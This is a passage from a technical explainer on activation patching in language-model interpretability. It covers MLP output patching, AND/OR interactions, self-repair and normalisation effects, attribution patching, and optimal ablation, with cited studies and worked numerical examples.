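Patching a whole MLP output is safer in one respect, because the block produced the inserted vector on the clean prompt. But the sum $r_{\text{corrupted}} + m_{\text{clean}}$ can still be a vector that no prompt produces, and later blocks may respond to it in unusual ways.

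Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect hidden pathways. In four models with up to 7 billion parameters, they planted pathways that were inactive on the test prompts, then patched the residual stream. Switching a pathway off shows exactly which patches depended on it. When the planted pathways could push individual neurons into unusual states, 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes on a task about choosing "he" or "she" relied mainly on those pathways.

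The distance between a patched activation and the nearest natural ones was a poor way to detect patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. On the same task, these patches were farther from natural activations than genuine successes only 21 to 46 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the answer through a hidden pathway, while a change that works through the genuine mechanism often has to be larger.

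Their alternative keeps later MLP neurons within the ranges seen in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference disappears. This measure ranks the two kinds of success correctly 82 to 100 per cent of the time for pathways that push single neurons out of range. It is much less reliable when every neuron stays in range and only their combination is unusual.

In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successes from standard methods depended on out-of-range neurons, and none of the successes from patching the whole stream did. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of DAS's 154 successes on subject-verb agreement depended on them when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the direction it would normally find and from the stream's main direction of variation. The low rates elsewhere are only partly reassuring, because the measure detects at most 2.6 per cent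 of planted pathways that keep neurons in range.

It would probably also miss the layer 8 direction. That patch moves the residual stream along a direction that later attention heads normally use, so later neurons could stay within their usual ranges.

### Checking a direction

For a direction in an MLP activation, the most useful checks are at the block itself:

1. Patch the whole MLP output between the same prompts. If this has little effect while the direction has a large one, the direction's effect is not the block's normal contribution. Opposing contributions or compensation by later modules could also make the whole patch look weak. A large effect doesn't prove the direction genuine, as the toy network shows.
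2. Split the direction into the part that $W_{\text{out}}$ cancels and the part it passes on, rescale the second part to unit length, and patch along it alone. In layer 8 this reduces the effect from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent. For the direction in the residual stream, a similar split based on what the later heads read reduces it only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent.
3. Compare the patched activation with natural ones after multiplying both by $W_{\text{out}}$. In the two-coordinate example, $(0,1)$ is only $\sqrt{2}$ away from each natural activation, while the natural activations are 2 apart, so distance alone would not flag it. The outputs do, because the patched block gives 1 and the natural runs give 0.

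## When later layers respond to the patch

If the readout is linear, noising and denoising a module should have effects of the same size. This prediction can fail badly, as it does in the invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Heimersheim and Nanda use random words as the corrupted prompt and patch each part of the circuit in both directions. Denoising identifies only the final neuron. Restoring the attention head's output doesn't help while a random word is still in place of "Peace", and restoring "Peace" doesn't help while the head is still copying a random word. Noising identifies every part, because corrupting either word, the head's output or the neuron's output is enough to lose "Prize".

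The neuron activates only when both of its inputs are present, so no fixed vector $w$ can describe how the score depends on the head. Changing the head's output has no effect on the score in the corrupted run, but in the clean run it accounts for the whole gap between the clean and corrupted scores.

### AND, OR and the interaction term

This neuron behaves like an AND gate. An OR gate responds fully when either input is present. To distinguish these gates from two independent contributions, a researcher can patch two modules separately and then together:

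$$\text{interaction} = \text{effect}(A \text{ and } B) - \text{effect}(A) - \text{effect}(B)$$

The interaction is positive for AND and negative for OR when effects are measured as the share of the gap that denoising recovers. The signs reverse when effects are measured as the share lost through noising.

| How A and B combine | Denoise A alone | Denoise both | Interaction (denoising) | Noise A alone | Noise both |
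|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds half | 50% | 100% | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| AND | 0% | 100% | +100% | 100% | 100% |
| OR | 100% | 100% | −100% | 0% | 100% |

A single neuron in a later MLP block can produce either an AND gate or an OR gate. Suppose A writes $a$ and B writes $b$, where each value is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. A neuron that computes $\max(0, a+b-1)$ outputs 1 only when both A and B are clean, which is AND. Subtracting that output from $a+b$ gives 1 when at least one is clean, which is OR.

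When two redundant modules act as an OR, so that either is enough to produce the answer, denoising either one appears to restore 100 per cent of the gap. A full recovery from denoising one MLP output therefore doesn't show that the model depends on that output. Noising one module instead makes it look useless, because the other still produces the answer.

The four-run check described earlier measures the same quantity, where A is the patched module and B is everything else that differs between the prompts.

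A negative interaction can occur without redundancy. In the linear chain, where an MLP block doubles what an earlier module supplies, the interaction is −2 because the earlier module's effect already includes the block's. The interaction term identifies a gate only when neither module receives the other's output.

When module A feeds into a later module B, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching, which sends the patched value to one chosen recipient and leaves the others unchanged. In the linear chain, this would separate what the earlier module adds directly from what it adds through the block. Unlike ordinary patching, path patching can also show whether A affects the answer only through B, or affects it directly while B amplifies or reduces the signal.

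### Later modules that make up for a loss

Trained models also show OR-like behaviour, which researchers call self-repair. After one module is damaged, later modules change their outputs and compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter language model with 32 layers and 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of a whole attention or MLP layer at the last position with that layer's output on other prompts, using 15 replacements each time. They measured the change in the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first.

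They also calculated each layer's direct effect on that logit. If later layers depend on a layer's output, removing that output should lower the logit by at least the layer's direct effect, but for most layers and prompts the logit fell by less. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. Late MLP layers, which often lower the top token's logit, lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted the token was removed.

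McGrath and colleagues report that about 70 per cent of the lost logit returns at the middle layers, where the response is strongest. This figure includes both larger attention contributions and weaker MLP suppression. Heimersheim and Nanda cite the work more broadly, for the claim that backups make up 0.7 of the lost effect. But the layer-by-layer regressions in the original work concern removed attention layers, so 0.7 is not a general estimate for a removed MLP block.

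*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example of erasure, the MLP response. An early module adds $x$ to a logit and a later one subtracts $0.7x$, so removing the early module lowers the logit by only $0.3x$. If the later module always subtracts 0.7 of what it receives, the system is linear, and noising and denoising the early module both change the score by $0.3x$. The linear readout still holds, but the early module's direct effect, $x$, overstates its total effect. Denoising the erasing block alone would lower the score by $0.7x$, which is −233 per cent of the $0.3x$ gap between the clean and corrupted scores.

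A backup module contributes only when the first module is missing. Suppose the first module adds 1 to the score in the clean run, the backup would add 0.7 in its absence, and neither adds anything in the corrupted run. Noising the first module lowers the score by only 0.3, while denoising it raises the score by 1. Noising therefore understates the module's contribution to the clean run, and denoising overstates how much the model depends on it. The interaction between the module and the rest of the model is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7.

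The response of later layers probably explains much of why denoising head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has a far larger effect than noising it. The head copies the right name to the output in indirect object identification, and GPT-2 small has known backups for the heads that do this.

### How much comes from normalisation

Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads instead of whole layers, in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, on up to a million tokens of ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

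On the 2 per cent of tokens where a head contributes most, later modules or normalisation compensated for the removal of many late heads. The amount of compensation varied greatly between heads and between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing a useful head improved the prediction. These results contradict the idea that models make up for 70 per cent of every late head's contribution.

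Self-repair occurred even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where attention and MLP blocks run in parallel and only the final normalisation follows. This happens because normalisation divides by the length of the residual stream. If removing a head's output shortens the stream from 10 to 8, a remaining contribution of 2 counts as 0.25 instead of 0.20.

Suppose a head contributes 2 to a score, the rest of the model contributes 4, and the stream has length 10. The normalised score is $6/10 = 0.6$. Removing the head at a fixed length would lower the score to $4/10 = 0.4$, so the head's direct effect is 0.2. But if the removal also shortens the stream to 8, the score is $4/8 = 0.5$, a drop of only 0.1. Dividing by the smaller length offsets half of the direct effect without any later module responding.

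Rushing and Nanda derive the general formula. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the removal, $z$ is the original logit and $d$ is the head's direct effect, then

$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d$$

In the example this gives $0.25 \times 0.6 - 1.25 \times 0.2 = -0.1$. The first term scales up whatever the rest of the model already predicts, so a small change in length can have a large effect. A ratio of 1.02, for instance, adds 0.2 to an existing logit difference of 10.

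The type of ablation affects how often the final normalisation's divisor falls. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributes most, the divisor fell in 91 per cent of cases when the head's output was replaced with its output on other text, in 99 per cent with mean ablation and in every case with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda suggest either freezing the normalisation or avoiding zero ablation. Repeating an MLP patch with the final divisor frozen would show how much of the patch's effect comes from rescaling.

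They estimate that normalisation compensates for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers. This figure is fragile because it depends on capping each token's percentage between 0 and 100, and they find the uncapped averages too extreme to interpret. Elsewhere they describe it as 30 per cent of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. For example, if total self-repair were 60 per cent of the direct effect, normalisation would account for half of the self-repair.

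The MLP response is harder to summarise because different neurons respond on different prompts. Rushing and Nanda examined neurons in the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M and found that none was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 per cent of tokens. Still, a few neurons often compensate strongly. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of the final layer's 11,008 neurons compensates for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect on more than 40 per cent of the selected tokens. These neurons usually lower the correct token's logit, and they lower it less after the head is removed.

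Picking the most helpful neuron after seeing the results also exaggerates its importance. About 40 per cent of the neurons changed a little, and many of these changes cancelled each other out, so the largest positive changes can add up to more than the whole layer's repair. Rushing and Nanda decided against giving an overall figure for sparse neurons because small changes in the experiment could alter it.

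### Layers that partly undo the previous one

Later layers also counteract earlier ones without any intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, adjacent layers in roughly the first two thirds of the network tend to add partly opposing vectors. The average cosine between these vectors is about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Vectors from layers further apart do not oppose each other on average.

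Most of the opposition seems to come from MLP blocks, because their outputs point partly against those of both the preceding attention block and the preceding MLP block. If two successive layers add vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 between them means the second removes a fifth of what the first added.

Patrawala and colleagues tested for a causal link by scaling one layer's contribution to the next layer's input from zero to double its usual size. As the contribution grew, the next layer's output opposed it more, roughly in proportion. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer's output often pointed in the same direction as the removed contribution, partly replacing it. This effect was strongest in early layers.

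These responses can shrink or enlarge the effect of an MLP patch. If the next layer adds $-\delta$ in response to a change $\delta$, the two cancel. If it adds $0.5\,\delta$, the change grows to $1.5\,\delta$. Patrawala and colleagues estimated such coefficients from the layers' derivatives. Where adjacent layers opposed each other, the coefficients for the fifty directions that carry the most of the earlier layer's contribution clustered near −1 and 0.5. Those directions account for only a little over 15 per cent of the contribution's variance, so the cluster near −1 doesn't mean that the next layer reverses most of the contribution.

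If later layers respond in proportion to the change, the readout can still be linear, but the direct effect is misleading. The evidence for proportionality is limited because the scaling test measured the angle between the vectors, not the length of the response. The finding could help explain why single-block patches are weak in Llama and Qwen models. It can't explain the negligible single-block effects in GPT-2 XL, because GPT-2 is one of the two families where adjacent layers don't oppose each other.

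Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that each layer produces several candidate features and the next layer uses the context to filter out the wrong ones. If they are right, a clean MLP output may have little effect in a corrupted run because the next layer filters it out as inconsistent with the rest of the prompt.

### Using the linear formula to estimate patches

Attribution patching uses the linear formula as a practical tool. It approximates $w$ by the gradient of the score with respect to the module's output, and multiplies this by the difference between the two runs' outputs. For noising, the estimate is

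$$\widehat{\text{effect}} = \big(m_{\text{corrupted}} - m_{\text{clean}}\big)\cdot \left.\frac{\partial D}{\partial m}\right|_{\text{clean run}}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of patching every module, whereas true patching needs a separate forward pass for each. AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) notes that a 1,024-token prompt in a 70-billion-parameter model can involve 2.7 billion neuron activations.

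Attribution patching's estimate is exact under a linear readout but can be badly wrong when the score levels off. Suppose the score is a value capped at 1, and the patched output moves that value from 0 in the corrupted run to 3 in the clean run. Actually patching the output changes the score by 1 in either direction. But the gradient is 0 in the clean run, so attribution patching estimates no effect from noising, and the gradient is 1 in the corrupted run, so it estimates an effect of 3 from denoising.

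The method can be accurate for every neuron and still wrong for the whole MLP output. If ten neurons each supply 0.3 of that value, denoising any one of them raises the score by 0.3, exactly as estimated. The estimate for the whole output is the sum of the neurons' estimates, which is 3. The true effect is 1.

Kramár and colleagues tested individual neurons and parts of attention heads in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one test, the clean prompt named Barcelona, with the answer Spain, and the corrupted prompt named Beijing. Attribution patching found the components with the largest effects using less compute than any alternative they tried. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated sentences. They did not test whole MLP outputs.

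For MLP outputs, Nanda's estimates were mostly good in GPT-2 small, but RelP reports a near-zero correlation for GPT-2 Large. These results may conflict less than they appear to, because a few very large errors can bring a correlation close to zero. The first MLP output is a likely source of such errors, since Nanda's estimates were poor there.

Kramár and colleagues found two ways the method misses important components. One is the levelling off described above, which they saw in attention, where a head may already give nearly all its weight to one token. Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the later steps.

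Attribution patching can also fail when a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.8, the true total is 0.2, but overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 4 per cent reduces the estimate to about 0.01. MLP blocks that erase most of what earlier modules added can cause this. In the Barcelona test, two of the worst misses among neurons had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects. AtP\* reduces the problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates, since the cancellation is unlikely to persist in all of them.

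Kramár and colleagues worry more about missed components than false alarms, because false alarms are easy to check with true patches. After checking the highest-ranked components, they patch random sets of the rest to put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be. This calculation assumes that effects roughly add. Random sets can also catch two redundant neurons, because some sets will contain both. Patching every neuron individually would miss them, since noising only one has no effect.

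The gap between the estimate and the true patch is also a test of linear readout. A large gap shows that the score responds nonlinearly to the patched output, but a small gap in one direction does not show that the response is linear. For example, the score could be $D = ab$, with $a$ and $b$ both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Attribution patching then estimates that noising $a$ lowers $D$ by 1 and that denoising $a$ leaves $D$ unchanged. Both estimates are exact, even though the system is an AND gate. A researcher therefore also has to check that the estimates from the clean and corrupted runs agree, which they do not here.

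### Removing information without inserting any

Replacing the Poland output with the France output removes what the block supplied about Poland, and it may also lead later layers to respond as if the prompt were about France. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. Spoofing also includes cases where the patch creates a combination of information that never occurred in training, and later layers may respond to it incoherently. Even replacing the output with zeros or an average can cause spoofing.

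Their optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage. If $M(x)$ is the model's prediction on prompt $x$, $M(x,a)$ its prediction with the module's output set to $a$, and $L$ the loss between two predictions, the constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M(x,a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Li and Janson find the constant by gradient descent on prompts from the task. It is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about any particular one. No other replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average, and Li and Janson attribute any extra damage from those other replacements to spoofing.

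On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, they compared it with other ablations of attention heads and MLP blocks:

| Ablation method | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median module) |
|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% |
| Output from another random prompt | 17.7% |
| Mean | 33.0% |
| Output from the same prompt with different names | 88.9% |

Ordinary noising with a well-matched prompt (last row) comes close to the minimum. For the median module, then, spoofing causes most of the damage from zero or mean ablation. This supports using matched prompts whenever they exist.

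Optimal ablation, like mean ablation in the toy capitals example, can still make a necessary block look irrelevant. If a block adds the same vector on every prompt, the best constant to replace its output with is that vector, so the ablation changes nothing. To detect vector addition, the researcher would have to find the constant on a wider range of text.

For factual recall, Li and Janson changed the corruption in causal tracing by replacing the subject's embeddings with a trained constant instead of adding random noise to them. They trained the constant on 60 per cent of their prompts and tested it on the rest. In GPT-2 XL, the average probability of the right answer was 30.6 per cent on clean prompts, 12.3 per cent with noise and 8.7 per cent with the constant, so noise evidently leaves some information about the subject in place.

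The constant gives a much sharper contrast between layers than noise does. Restoring the attention outputs of layers 30 to 34 at the last position recovers 42.6 per cent of the lost probability, compared with a peak of 20.2 per cent under noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery is 1.7 per cent with the constant, down from 7.0 per cent with noise. The effects of single attention layers also become visible, with layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovering more than 8 per cent.

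The higher peak is partly a product of the method, because Li and Janson train the constant to bring the restored run as close as possible to the clean one. The low values are more convincing, since the same training couldn't make those layers recover much. All these figures are for attention outputs, so they don't show whether single MLP outputs at the subject's last token would also stand out. Repeating the test on those MLP outputs would show whether their negligible effects in the original tracing experiment came partly from the noise.
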